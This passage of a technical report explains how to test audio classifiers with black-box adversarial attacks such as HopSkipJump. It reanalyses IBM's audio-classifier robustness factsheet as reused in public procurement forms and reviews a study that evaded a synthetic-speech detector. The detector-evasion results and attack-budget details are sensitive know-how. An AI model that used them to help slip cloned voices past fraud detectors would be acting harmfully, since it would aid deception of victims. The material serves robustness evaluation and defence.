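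### How many queries a ten-second clip needs

The estimated direction is poor in high dimensions, and a short derivation shows how fast it gets worse as recordings get longer.

Let n be the direction of the true gradient, with length 1, and let u be a random probe direction, also with length 1, in d dimensions. The squares of u's d components add up to 1, so its component along n has a variance of 1/d. When d is large this component is close to normally distributed, and its average size is √(2/(πd)). On a flat boundary, once HopSkipJump has reversed the failed probes, the average of all B probes has a component of √(2/(πd)) along n. The rest of each probe points in a random direction. Averaging B nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length about 1/√B. Dividing the useful component by the total length gives the expected cosine:

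cos ≈ √(2/(πd)) ÷ (1/√B) = √(2B/(πd)).

This holds when B is much smaller than d. The figures below are this report's own calculations from this formula and the published settings, not measurements on a classifier.

| Input | d | Cosine with 100 probes | Probes needed for a cosine of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 1 second at 8 kHz | 8,000 | 0.09 | 260 |
| 10 seconds at 16 kHz | 160,000 | 0.02 | 5,200 |

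Suppose the boundary is flat and the search starts at 100 times the minimum distance. With the published step and batch sizes, 11 iterations bring the small image to about 1.7 times the minimum, but the ten-second clip only to about 10 times. After 50 iterations, the clip is still at about 3.5 times the minimum. Real boundaries are curved, so these figures don't predict the results of a real attack, but they show that a budget taken from an image paper can make an audio classifier look several times more robust than it is.

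The 11 iterations take about 2,600 gradient probes, the sum of 100√t for t from 1 to 11. Each search back to the boundary takes another 26 queries under L2, because the threshold d^(−3/2) is about 1 in 64 million. Under L-infinity it takes 35. With the final search and the step checks, the L2 total is about 2,900 queries per clip.

ART's demonstration on a photograph shows how much a default stopping point matters. The photograph has 150,528 values, nearly as many as the ten-second clip, and the demonstration uses a tenth of the usual number of probes. The L2 distance fell from 15,147 at the start to 3,022 after 50 iterations and 637 after 190, when it was still falling.

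The right query budget depends on the purpose of the test. To model an outsider, the tester can use the number of queries the service would allow one customer. To estimate the minimum distance, the tester should run the attack until the distance stops falling, which a plot of distance against queries will show. At one query per second, a clip that takes 2,900 queries takes 48 minutes and 100 such clips take 80 hours, so a tester with access to the model should run it locally.

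### Which clips to test

Chen and colleagues attacked only correctly classified inputs, drawn evenly from the classes, and this rule also suits audio. An untargeted attack in HEART alters a clip to change the classifier's original prediction. If that prediction was wrong, the attack may "succeed" by producing the correct label.

The clips that the classifier got wrong still count towards robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues combine the two figures as

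accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − success rate),

where the success rate is the share of attacked clips with an adversarial example within the chosen distance. A classifier that is right on 80% of clips and loses 60% of those to the attack has an accuracy of 32%.

With 100 clips, an attack success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and using fewer clips widens it. Splitting the clips evenly between classes gives rare sounds the same weight as common ones, so the test may not match the mix of sounds in deployment.

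### When the answer counts as changed

HEART compares only the highest-scoring label, so swapping "Rain" and "Thunder" at the top of the list would count as a success. *Foolbox* (2017) supports a stricter criterion, top-k misclassification, which requires the original label to drop out of the k highest-scoring labels. Any perturbation that achieves this also changes the top label, so the minimum distance is at least as large as under HEART's criterion.

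Often neither rule matches how the deployer uses the output. If a gunshot detector raises an alarm whenever the "gunshot" score exceeds 0.5, only that score crossing 0.5 matters, regardless of the other labels. The tester can wrap the classifier in a function that returns "alarm" or "no alarm" and attack the wrapped version. In HEART, the function should return two scores, one for each outcome, because the code rejects a two-class model with a single output.

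The rule also has to cover refusals, because some systems answer "unknown" when their confidence is low. That answer is a success for an attacker who wants to suppress an alarm but a failure for one who wants a false label. Chen and colleagues warn that decision-based attacks may work poorly when an "unknown" class separates the other classes, because the attack can no longer probe a boundary between two of them.

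### The rounding trap

A test on arrays of floating-point numbers can find adversarial examples that are no longer adversarial once saved as sound files. HopSkipJump is especially prone to this because its probes are so small. The figures here are again original calculations.

In a ten-second clip of 160,000 samples, a perturbation that changes a typical sample by 40 steps of the 16-bit scale amounts to an L2 distance of 16,000. HopSkipJump's published probe length is this distance divided by d, the number of samples, which gives 0.1. A probe of that length changes each sample by about 0.00025 of a step. A 16-bit file can hold only whole steps, so after saving, all but about 30 samples have the values they would have had without the probe.

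Rounding also moves the boundary point by up to half a step per sample, or about 115 in L2 distance, which is over a thousand times the length of the probe. The rounded point therefore lands clearly on one side of the boundary. Nearly all the probes around it get the same label, so the estimated direction is close to random. An attacker who submits 16-bit files and sees only the final label, as in MixedTruth, would face this problem with every batch.

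Even arrays do not fully preserve the probe, because neural networks usually compute in 32-bit floating point. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring 32-bit values near 0.1 are about 7.5 billionths apart. The probe moves each sample by about the same amount, so rounding distorts it.

Longer probes are more likely to survive rounding to whole steps. In this example, the 1% probes in Holistic AI's code have an L2 length of 160, which moves a typical sample by 0.4 of a step. Under L-infinity, the same code sets the probe's L2 length to 1% of the L-infinity distance. If no sample has changed by more than 40 steps, the probe moves each one by only about 0.001 of a step. For file-based tests, a probe length of about √d steps, 400 for this clip, moves a typical sample by one step. However, the estimated direction is less accurate if the boundary bends within that distance.

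Rounding can also make the finished example fail when it is saved. The published algorithm ends just past the decision boundary, and rounding is about equally likely to move the recording toward the boundary or away from it. If the boundary is flat, roughly half of the examples would return to the correct label. Code that stops after a step away from the boundary returns a more heavily perturbed example that is more likely to stay misclassified.

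The tester should save every finished example in the format the service accepts, reload it, then classify it and measure its distance again. Rounding each query during the attack is better still, because every successful example is then a real file. The array result remains valid for an attacker who can feed numbers directly to the model, but it doesn't show whether an attack using files would succeed.

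### Software and its defaults

ART and Foolbox both include HopSkipJump. HEART wraps the ART version and shows these defaults:

| Setting | Default in HEART | Consequence for a ten-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L2 | The tester must request L-infinity separately |
| Goal | Untargeted | |
| Iterations | 50 | About 24,000 gradient probes |
| Probes in the first iteration | 100 | Expected cosine of 0.02 |
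| Maximum probes per iteration | 10,000 | No effect within 50 iterations |
| Random starts tried | 100 | Often useless for a targeted attack |

In the notes to their code, Chen and colleagues explain that the maximum limits the probes in each iteration, not the whole attack, and that anyone comparing attacks has to add a separate query counter. HEART includes a counter and logs the L2 distance of each successful query, even when the attack is minimising L-infinity, but it doesn't log the altered input. The example in its documentation uses only 10 probes per iteration, on small images. On a ten-second clip, the same setting would give an expected cosine of 0.006.

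Foolbox version 3 runs on models built in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and has included HopSkipJump since release 3.1.0. A user of an older version reported on GitHub that the attack kept minimising L2 even with L-infinity selected. A tester can catch this error by computing both distances between the original audio and the attack's output. An L-infinity attack changes many samples by nearly the same amount, while an L2 attack usually leaves a few large peaks.

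ART also has an audio example, a white-box attack on a network that recognises spoken digits from one second of sound at 8 kHz. It shows how to load a waveform model and set the clipping range, and the same wrapper works for HopSkipJump. The example also illustrates the rounding problem, because it limits the change in each sample to 0.2 or 0.5 of a step on the 16-bit scale, and a 16-bit file can't store fractions of a step.

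### Why speech recognisers need other methods

A sound classifier gives every input some label, so there is always a boundary between two recordings with different labels. Speech recognisers, however, can return nothing. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed the spoken commands "stop" and "backward", and Google's speech service gave no transcription of the result. Google's image service, by contrast, labelled a mixed picture of a cat and a dog "cat" with 89% confidence. They concluded that each command occupies a separate region surrounded by inputs that the recogniser rejects. A binary search between two commands then makes its queries in the gap between those regions, where the responses don't show which direction to search.

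Two attacks from the early 2020s dealt with this in different ways. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Occam, which treats the task as a large optimisation problem with sudden jumps instead of following a boundary. It divides the audio samples into groups and improves each group with an evolution strategy, which draws many candidates and builds the next set around the best ones. The attack succeeded every time on commercial speech and speaker recognition services, using about 30,000 queries for speech recognition and about 10,000 for speaker recognition. The average SNR was 14 dB, so the perturbation was substantial, with about a fifth of the amplitude of the original.

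PhantomSound, an attack by Guo and colleagues, searches with phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, because random noise tends to make the recogniser reject the recording. It needed about 300 queries, or five minutes, for an untargeted attack and about 1,500 for a targeted one, while HopSkipJump needs thousands. This suggests that using the structure of speech can save more queries than improving the gradient estimate. A failed HopSkipJump run against a speech recogniser is therefore poor evidence that the recogniser is robust.

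### Settings that a report must state

Another tester can repeat the attack and interpret its distances only if the report gives:

- the model version and every processing step between the file and the network;
- whether the attack changed the waveform or the spectrogram, with the duration, sampling rate, amplitude scale and clipping range;
- the norm that the attack minimised and the norm of the reported distances;
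- the attacker's goal and the rule for a changed answer, including any score threshold and the treatment of "unknown" or empty answers;
- the starting sounds, the number of starts per clip and the number of clips for which no start worked;
- the library and its version, the number of iterations, the probes per iteration, the probe length and the search threshold;
- the total number of queries per clip, including those for starts and searches;
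- the number of clips, how the tester chose them and the classifier's accuracy before the attack;
- the spread of distances as well as the median, with failed attacks listed separately and never entered as zero;
- whether the results come from arrays or saved files, and how many examples still worked after reloading.

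## Reading a published result: the IBM audio classifier factsheet

IBM published its HopSkipJump result for the MAX Audio Classifier with almost none of these settings. The ten distances are still somewhat informative, because the audio format and the geometry of the two norms limit what they can mean.

### From a developers' catalogue to a purchasing form

IBM offered the classifier in its Model Asset eXchange (MAX), an open-source catalogue of models for software developers. The network learned its 527 classes from AudioSet, a Google collection of labelled YouTube clips. About 90% of that audio is speech or music, and IBM notes that the classifier tends to do best on those two.

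The factsheet puts the classifier's mean average precision at 0.357. To compute this, a tester takes one class at a time and ranks all test clips by their score for it. At each clip that really contains the sound, the tester notes what share of the clips ranked so far contain it. The tester averages these shares within each class and then across classes. A perfect ranking gives 1. A second figure, the area under the curve, is 0.968. It means that if someone picks one clip with a given sound and one without, the first gets the higher score 96.8% of the time on average. (A third, d-prime, restates the second on another scale.)

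The first two figures are compatible because most sounds are rare. If 10 clips in 10,000 contain a sound, an error rate of 3.2% still ranks about 320 clips without the sound above a clip that has it. The factsheet does not give the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly, and neither figure measures it.

According to the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023), IBM drafted the factsheet from interviews with the data scientists who built the model, then revised it with experts and possible users. The process took about a week. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, describe the intended reader as a developer choosing a model to build into a larger service. They also imagine a city that uses another MAX model, the Object Detector, to sort photographs of street damage. They conclude that the city's AI ethics review board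 would need a different template, with less about the model's architecture and more about data handling, bias and inputs the service handles poorly.

Cities got the developers' version of the factsheet. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, San José started the coalition in 2023 after vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, and the coalition published its FactSheet on 13 March 2024. The completed example in the form attributes IBM's classifier to a fictitious company, XYZ Technologies, and includes details that don't belong to the model, such as a web portal showing the system's effect on "transit performance".

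*PICAE AI FactSheet*, a copy of IBM's factsheet on the note-sharing site HackMD, has the same robustness table without these additions. It also has a row that the coalition's example lacks: "No domain shift evaluation occurred." This means nobody tested the classifier on recordings that differ from its training data. That row would have been more useful to a city official than the table of distances. It probably comes from IBM, since IBM's factsheet for the Object Detector has the same sentence under the same heading.

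Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, digitally signed on 25 March 2025, reproduces the form's example in full. The county's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy makes purchasing staff responsible for requiring vendors to complete the form, and the City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy* lists the form as one way for vendors to supply technical documentation. By August 2025, the GovAI Coalition (2025) had more than 850 member agencies. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that more than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form.

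A later version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, drops the IBM example and adds a row on data protection. ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025), from an association of city and county managers, is also based on the coalition's questions. Without an example, vendors have to guess what a good answer looks like. But people copy examples, so the IBM one is worth checking. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) interviewed a healthcare AI team that was writing factsheets. Of the four members who had used IBM's website, two named the sample factsheets among its most useful resources.

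### What the table reports

Below the sentence that the classifier "is not robust", IBM gives these distances:

| Percentile | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 887.0 (200.9) | 5.5 (4.9) |
| 10th | 1,496.6 (720.6) | 7.53 (5.73) |
| 15th | 3,723.1 (4,707.2) | 52.8 (41.8) |
| 25th | 7,187.9 (---) | 187.6 (198.1) |
| 50th | 11,538.6 (---) | 502.8 (---) |

The numbers in brackets are values of a fitted curve at 11 iterations. Dashes mean that IBM could not fit a curve or that the curve gave a negative distance.

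The first row appears to mean that, for 5% of the clips, the attack changed the classifier's answer with an L2 perturbation of 887.0 or less. For half of the clips, it needed no more than 11,538.6. The true minimum distances may be smaller. The table stops at the median, and on the other half of the clips the attack may have needed much larger changes or failed.

### Working out the units

IBM gives no units for the distances, but their sizes rule out some possibilities. The samples can't have run from -1 to 1, because then no sample could change by more than 2, and the smallest L-infinity distance in the table is 5.5. The attack also can't have altered the output of the model's first stage, which turns ten seconds of sound into 1,280 numbers between 0 and 1. Even if IBM had stored those numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, none could change by 502.8.

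The unit of distance could well be one step of the 16-bit scale, since the classifier takes 16-bit files. A spectrogram of raw energies could also produce distances of this size, though nothing in the factsheet suggests that IBM attacked one. The factsheet also omits the sampling rate. The conversions below assume 16-bit steps and a 16 kHz sampling rate, which gives d = 160,000 samples for a ten-second clip.

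### From distances to decibels

An L2 distance becomes easier to interpret as a typical change per sample. The root mean square (RMS) of a perturbation δ is the square root of its average squared value:

RMS(δ) = ‖δ‖₂ / √d.

With √d = 400, a distance of 887.0 is an RMS change of 2.22 steps. Its level relative to full scale is

20 · log₁₀(2.22 / 32,768) = -83.4 dBFS.

An L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single sample, so it needs no division. A distance of 5.5 gives 20 · log₁₀(5.5 / 32,768) = -75.5 dBFS. This is a peak level and the L2 figure is an average level, so the two are not directly comparable.

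The SNR can use RMS values instead of L2 norms, because the recording x and the perturbation δ have the same number of samples and √d cancels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(δ)).

A ratio becomes a difference in decibels, so the SNR is the level of the recording minus the level of the perturbation. For a recording with an RMS level of -20 dBFS and a perturbation at -83.4 dBFS, the SNR is 63.4 dB.

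An L-infinity distance gives only a lower limit on the SNR. The perturbation has the most energy when every sample changes by the full distance, which makes its RMS equal its peak. For the same recording, a distance of 5.5 therefore means an SNR of at least 55.5 dB.

| Percentile | RMS change from L2 (steps) | RMS level (dBFS) | SNR at -20 dBFS (dB) | Peak level from L-infinity (dBFS) | Lowest possible SNR at -20 dBFS (dB) |
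|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.2 | -83.4 | 63.4 | -75.5 | 55.5 |
| 10th | 3.7 | -78.8 | 58.8 | -72.8 | 52.8 |
| 15th | 9.3 | -70.9 | 50.9 | -55.9 | 35.9 |
| 25th | 18.0 | -65.2 | 45.2 | -44.8 | 24.8 |
| 50th | 28.8 | -61.1 | 41.1 | -36.3 | 16.3 |

A recording at -20 dBFS has an RMS of about 3,277 steps, so the amplitude of the median L2 perturbation is less than 1% of the recording's. For quieter recordings, the SNR falls by one decibel for every decibel the level drops. At -40 dBFS, the median SNR is 21.1 dB, and the perturbation's amplitude is almost 9% of the recording's. IBM does not report how loud its clips were, so the actual SNRs can't be calculated from the table.

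The sampling rate matters less. At 44.1 kHz, a ten-second clip has 441,000 samples and √d is about 664. The median L2 distance then corresponds to an RMS change of 17.4 steps instead of 28.8, which is a level of -65.5 dBFS and an SNR of 45.5 dB. Every L2 row shifts by 4.4 dB, and the L-infinity peak levels do not change.

### Checking the table against itself

The bracketed numbers are hard to interpret. IBM doesn't describe the curve or say how many iterations produced the measured distances. If IBM ran fewer than 11 iterations and used the curve to extrapolate, the fitted distances should be no larger than the measured ones, because a tester who keeps the best result so far never ends up with a larger distance. Two are larger. The fitted 4,707.2 is 26% above the measured 3,723.1, and 198.1 is 6% above 187.6. If IBM ran more than 11 iterations, the fitted distances should be larger, but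 five of the seven are smaller. If it ran exactly 11, a fitted value of 200.9 is a very poor match for a measured 887.0.

IBM may have recorded the latest distance instead of the best one. Some distances could then rise from one iteration to the next, which might explain the two high values. Either way, a curve that can return a negative distance has the wrong shape for extrapolation, so the brackets are best ignored. At the published settings, 11 iterations would take about 2,900 queries per clip, but the table does not show that IBM used that many.

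The L-infinity column has a different problem. The L-infinity attack minimises the largest change to any sample, so its largest change should be smaller than that of the L2 attack, which minimises total energy. IBM doesn't give the L-infinity distances of its L2 perturbations, but a reader can estimate them. HopSkipJump estimates each direction from a few hundred or a few thousand probes in 160,000 dimensions, so the directions are mostly random and the L2 perturbations should resemble noise. In 160,000 samples of Gaussian noise, the largest value is typically about 4.6 times the RMS.

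| Percentile | Estimated L-infinity distance of the L2 perturbation | Distance from the L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10th | 17 | 7.53 |
| 15th | 43 | 52.8 |
| 25th | 83 | 187.6 |
| 50th | 133 | 502.8 |

On the easiest clips, the L-infinity attack finds smaller perturbations than the estimate, as it should. At the median, its distance of 502.8 steps is almost four times the estimate. The most likely explanation is that IBM stopped the L-infinity search too early on the harder clips, so 502.8 mostly reflects the length of the search. The L2 perturbations could have had much higher peaks if they were concentrated in a few loud moments, but the peak would have to be 17 times the RMS to reach 502.8. IBM may also have used different clips for the two attacks. If neither of these alternatives is true, the median minimum L-infinity distance is probably below 133 steps, or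 about -48 dBFS. The L2 distances may also be too large, since nothing in the table shows that the L2 search had converged.

All five L-infinity distances include fractions, although a sample in a 16-bit file can change only by whole steps. The fractions could come from software that interpolates between neighbouring clips when it calculates a percentile. They could also arise if IBM attacked arrays of decimal numbers and never saved the results as sound files. In that case, rounding the samples to whole steps could undo some of the smallest perturbations, since the RMS change in the 5th-percentile row is only 2.2 steps.

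### What IBM left out

IBM's factsheet for the Object Detector, which Richards and colleagues reproduce, gives a fuller account than the audio classifier factsheet. It describes a test with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack had no direct access to gradients, so it estimated them from the model's outputs.

| | Object Detector | Audio Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 100 images, drawn at random from a named public set | Number and selection missing |
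| Search effort | One step, with 15 samples per gradient estimate | Missing for the measured distances |
| Thresholds (epsilon) | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | None |
| Units | Steps of a 0–255 colour scale | Missing |
| Attacker's goal | Untargeted | Missing |
| What counts as a failure | The model returns fewer objects or loses one of the original labels | Missing |

The Object Detector test was weak because it took only one step. IBM warns that more iterations or direct access to the gradients would probably reduce the model's stability further. The Object Detector factsheet also lists attacks that IBM did not try and includes a test on ordinary image noise and blur. Readers can therefore judge how weak the test was, which they cannot do for the audio classifier.

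To calculate a success rate from a list of distances, a tester has to choose a distance threshold. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. The attack succeeded on 11.0% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, using at most 50,000 queries, which left the classifier with 87.58% accuracy. Another team can repeat that test and compare the result. From IBM's table, a reader can calculate that the attack changed about 10% of the classifier's answers within an L2 distance of 1,496.6. But the factsheet omits the number of queries and the original accuracy, so the reader can't calculate accuracy under attack.

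The reliability of the first rows depends on the number of clips. If IBM used 100 clips, matching the 100 images in its other test, the 5th percentile is roughly the fifth-smallest distance. A 95% confidence interval for it would run from about the smallest distance to the tenth-smallest, so the true 5th percentile could be as high as the value in the next row, 1,496.6. With 20 clips, the first row would depend on one or two recordings.

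The most important omission is probably the rule for what counts as a changed answer. If IBM counted any change in the top label, some of the smallest distances may come from clips on which two correct labels, such as "Rain" and "Thunder", had nearly equal scores. This might explain why the L-infinity distance increases sevenfold between the 10th and 15th percentiles, although chance could also produce that jump in a small sample. The table could therefore make the classifier look more fragile than it is in practice. An unfinished search would instead make it look more robust than it is.

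### A question about outliers

The blank form has two questions under "Robustness": how the system handles outliers, and whether corrections by human users feed back into it. An outlier is an input that differs markedly from most of the data, such as a recording from a broken microphone or a sound that belongs to none of the classes. The adversarial examples in IBM's table are constructed to be close to ordinary recordings, so the distances don't show how the system handles outliers. The example factsheet answers the second question by stating, in one sentence, that overwritten decisions go back into the system.

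IBM wrote its text for a template with "robustness" as a performance metric, and the mismatch arose when the coalition placed that text under its own question. Both questions are useful to a city, but a vendor can't tell from the form which kind of robustness the city is asking about. The later version keeps the outlier question but drops the example, so a vendor could answer it fully without mentioning deliberate attacks.

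Few vendors provide numbers of either kind. Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 39 completed FactSheets and found no performance results in 21 of them, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. None of the results vendors did report came from a public dataset. The IBM example is unusually informative because it gives three accuracy figures and ten distances for a model anyone can download. The coalition's own reviews mainly check whether a form is complete, so each agency has to interpret the answers itself.

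### What a procurement officer can conclude

An officer who received IBM's factsheet from a real vendor could conclude that the classifier's answers can be deliberately manipulated. An attack that used only the classifier's labels changed the answer on at least half of the test clips. If the units are 16-bit steps, the L2 changes were small compared with a normally loud recording. A longer search could only strengthen this finding, which is a good reason not to rely on the label alone when someone gains from a wrong answer and can alter the file before it reaches the classifier.

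The officer could not conclude that the other half of the clips would resist an attack, or that the altered recordings would still work as saved files. The officer also could not use the table to predict errors caused by traffic noise or a cheap microphone. The example lists low-quality audio and clips with more than two kinds of sound as poor conditions, but gives no error rates for them.

Comparing vendors by the distances they report is risky unless the amplitude scale, clip length and search effort all match. For example, IBM's median L2 distance of 11,538.6 would be 0.35 if amplitudes were scaled from -1 to 1.

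A vendor that discloses a weakness can also look worse than one that never tested for it. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the evaluations in completed forms rarely revealed limitations or potential harms, and several vendors described the form as a chance to promote their product. So an empty robustness field is not evidence that a classifier is harder to fool than IBM's. IBM's distances are not evidence about any other product either, and an officer who sees 887.0 or 502.8 on a vendor's form should suspect that the vendor copied IBM's example.

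Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that agencies can treat a vague answer as an opportunity to ask more questions. The first question about IBM's table is what counted as a changed answer. Without knowing that, the officer can't tell whether a distance of 887.0 means that the classifier missed a gunshot or that it listed "Thunder" before "Rain".

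## Judging whether a successful attack is usable

Even if IBM's distance of 887.0 did mean a missed gunshot, the attacker might gain nothing. The altered file may have to go through an MP3 encoder that undoes the change, or the added noise may be so loud that the recording is useless.

Whether a successful attack is usable depends on the attacker's purpose. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs clear words, a recognisable speaker and nothing that makes the victim suspicious. Someone who uploads violent footage past a moderation filter can accept a fair amount of hiss. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore requires only that altered audio sound plausible, not that the alteration be inaudible. A prankster who sets off a false gunshot alarm needs to fool a listener only if someone plays the recording back before sending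 the police.

### The MixedTruth experiment

In the MixedTruth study of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured the gap between changing a label and producing a usable recording. They attacked TruMix, their own detector of synthetic speech and synthetic background sound. TruMix has eight classes, because speech and background can each be real, synthetic or absent, but cannot both be absent. Its accuracy on unaltered recordings, averaged over the classes, is 86.9%.

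The attacker wants a recording with synthetic parts to pass as entirely real. Changing the predicted class from "synthetic speech, real background" to "real speech, synthetic background" would still raise an alert. The team took 500 correctly classified recordings from each of four classes and ran the targeted L-infinity version of HopSkipJump on all 2,000. They saved each altered waveform after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 queries, counting those used to find a starting sound. They then reloaded and reclassified every file to check that rounding had not undone the attack.

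An attack counts as a valid evasion if the saved recording meets four conditions:

- TruMix gives it the wanted label.
- Its content score is above 80%. An automatic transcriber writes down the words, and the score is 1 minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the true transcript.
- Its speaker score is above 80%. This is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers that describe the voice before and after the attack.
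- Its SNR is at least 20 dB, so the perturbation has at most a tenth of the original's amplitude.

| Queries | Wanted label | Average content score | Average speaker score | Average SNR (dB) | Valid evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 2.4% | 63.9% | -1.2 | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 13.1% | 72.4% | 4.0 | 5.25% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 24.4% | 80.3% | 9.0 | 9.75% |

A targeted HopSkipJump run starts from a recording that already has the target label, so its success rate at producing that label is close to 100%. After 100 queries, the attack has barely begun its first batch of probes, and the perturbation has more energy than the original recording.

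The results after 5,000 queries differ greatly between the four classes:

| Original recording | Average content score | Average SNR (dB) | Valid evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech, synthetic background | 49.7% | 17.7 | 23.5% |
| Synthetic speech, real background | 25.5% | 8.6 | 10.5% |
| Synthetic speech, synthetic background | 18.3% | 6.8 | 4.5% |
| Synthetic speech alone | 4.0% | 2.7 | 0.5% |

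Zheng and colleagues suggest that the first class is the easiest because its speech is already real, so the attack mainly has to disguise the background. For synthetic speech alone, the attack has to change how the classifier labels the voice without degrading it.

### Why 9.75% is probably too low

The attack was still improving when it stopped. Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, the average SNR rose by 4.9 dB and the share of valid evasions nearly doubled. At HopSkipJump's published settings, 5,000 queries are enough for only about 16 iterations.

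The attack also minimised the L-infinity distance, but the test's SNR condition limits the L2 distance. The L2 version of the attack might have produced more valid evasions from the same number of queries.

The content score is probably too strict. In a separate white-box test on TruMix, the average content score was 61% at an average SNR of 45 dB, which means the perturbation's amplitude was about 0.5% of the recording's. A change that small is unlikely to garble four words in ten. The transcriber probably mistranscribed many of the recordings before they were altered, so the altered versions could never count as valid evasions. A tester can avoid this by scoring the originals first and leaving out any that fail.

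The rates also seem to come from fewer recordings than the 2,000 attacked. Every rate of valid evasion for a single class is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits 200 recordings per class. With 500 per class, the rates would be multiples of 0.2%. If there were 200 per class, 9.75% is 78 recordings out of 800, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and the 0.5% for synthetic speech is one recording.

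The white-box results are the clearest evidence that the low rate does not mean the classifier is safe. Zheng and colleagues launched 4,000 attacks at each setting with projected gradient descent. When no sample could change by more than 0.0005 (about 16 steps of the 16-bit scale), 75.5% of the attacks got the wanted label, and at 0.004, 97.1% did. Between 22% and 27% were valid evasions, even though the strict content score applied here too. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reached 99.2%, with 26.4% valid. Small, effective perturbations therefore exist for most of these recordings, but HopSkipJump had not found them after 5,000 queries.

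Attacks were much less successful when the attacker had no access to the model and prepared the audio on a substitute. The team trained another detector on the same data as TruMix, attacked it and submitted the resulting audio to TruMix. Only 12.6% of the files got the label the attacker wanted, and 1.13% were valid evasions. The share that got the wanted label was 25.4% for synthetic speech over a real background and 23.1% for synthetic speech alone, but 0.9% for both classes with a synthetic background. The substitute was built on a speech model, which may explain why its errors about backgrounds did not carry over to TruMix. Attacks prepared on a substitute that handles backgrounds better could succeed more often.

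### Reverberation without any queries

An attacker may not need HopSkipJump. Zheng and colleagues also applied ordinary audio effects to 1,000 recordings without querying the detector. TruMix classified 4.7% of the unmodified recordings as real, and 22.4% when the speech had the reverberation of a large room. The rate was lower, at 16.0%, when both speech and background had that reverberation, perhaps because they still seemed to come from the same place.

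The 22.4% success rate for reverberation is not directly comparable with HopSkipJump's 9.75%, because it counts every recording that received the wanted label, whether or not the words and the voice survived. Counted the same way, HopSkipJump's rate is 99.8%. The reverberation test also includes recordings that TruMix got wrong to begin with, while the HopSkipJump test left them out.

Applying the definition of valid evasion to both would not make the comparison fair, because reverberation would usually fail the SNR condition. Reverberation adds delayed copies of the sound, and a single echo at half the original amplitude lowers the SNR to about 6 dB, even though speech with such an echo can be perfectly clear. A fairer comparison would drop the SNR condition, keep the content and speaker scores, and use the same recordings for both. Even without that comparison, the rise from 4.7% to 22.4%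 shows that someone with a cloned voice and basic editing software has a reasonable chance of getting past TruMix.

### What SNR misses about hearing

SNR compares total energies, so it ignores when the perturbation occurs and can be high even if the perturbation is well above the background noise during a pause. For example, a ten-second clip might contain five seconds of speech at -20 dBFS followed by five seconds of room noise at -70 dBFS. Adding a steady hiss at -60 dBFS gives an SNR of 37 dB over the whole clip, 40 dB during the speech and -10 dB in the pause. If the units in IBM's table are 16-bit steps, its median L2 perturbation is at -61 dBFS, nearly the same level as this hiss.

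*TransferBreaker* (2026) found this pattern in about four hours of Polish speech with perturbations at an SNR of 27 dB. The perturbed speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility. It scored only 3.0 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs up to about 4.5, mainly because of faint hiss between words.

Hearing also depends on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) used each clean recording to calculate how loud a perturbation could be at each frequency before a listener should notice it, and penalised only the energy above that threshold. Their attack changed the heatmaps that explain a detector's decision without changing the decision, but hiding the perturbation is the same problem. Its median PESQ score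 was between 3.8 and 4.4 on three detectors, compared with about 2.8 for an attack that limited only the L-infinity distance. Dense rock and electronic music was the easiest to manipulate unnoticed, while sparse classical and acoustic pieces with frequent silences were the hardest.

Audibility also depends on frequency. The ear is most sensitive at a few thousand hertz, and a 50 Hz tone has to be roughly 50 dB stronger than a 3,000 Hz tone to be heard. One perturbation can therefore be audible while another with the same SNR is not.

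SNR can also be low when a listener would notice nothing wrong. Halving the volume of a recording gives an SNR of 6 dB. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample at 16 kHz gives about 8 dB, although the result sounds identical.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compared SNR with the judgements of 200 volunteers. The volunteers rated the similarity of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips, and also chose which of two altered versions was closer to the original. The rank correlation with SNR was 0.18 for the ratings and 0.26 for the choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the choices, the best existing measure reached 0.44, and the paper's own model, trained for this purpose, reached 0.65. The alterations included changes of pitch and speed, for which a sample-by-sample difference means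 very little, so SNR probably does better on added noise alone.

### What listeners hear

In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) asked 18 people to listen to one-second spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". The perturbations were universal, so one fixed noise had to work on any recording of a given command. Such noise has to be stronger than a perturbation fitted to a single recording, and in an early trial the researchers judged the fitted kind clearly imperceptible.

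Earlier studies on speech usually measured the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording and considered anything below -32 dB acceptable. Apart from recordings of silence, about 90% or more of the altered clips met that limit.

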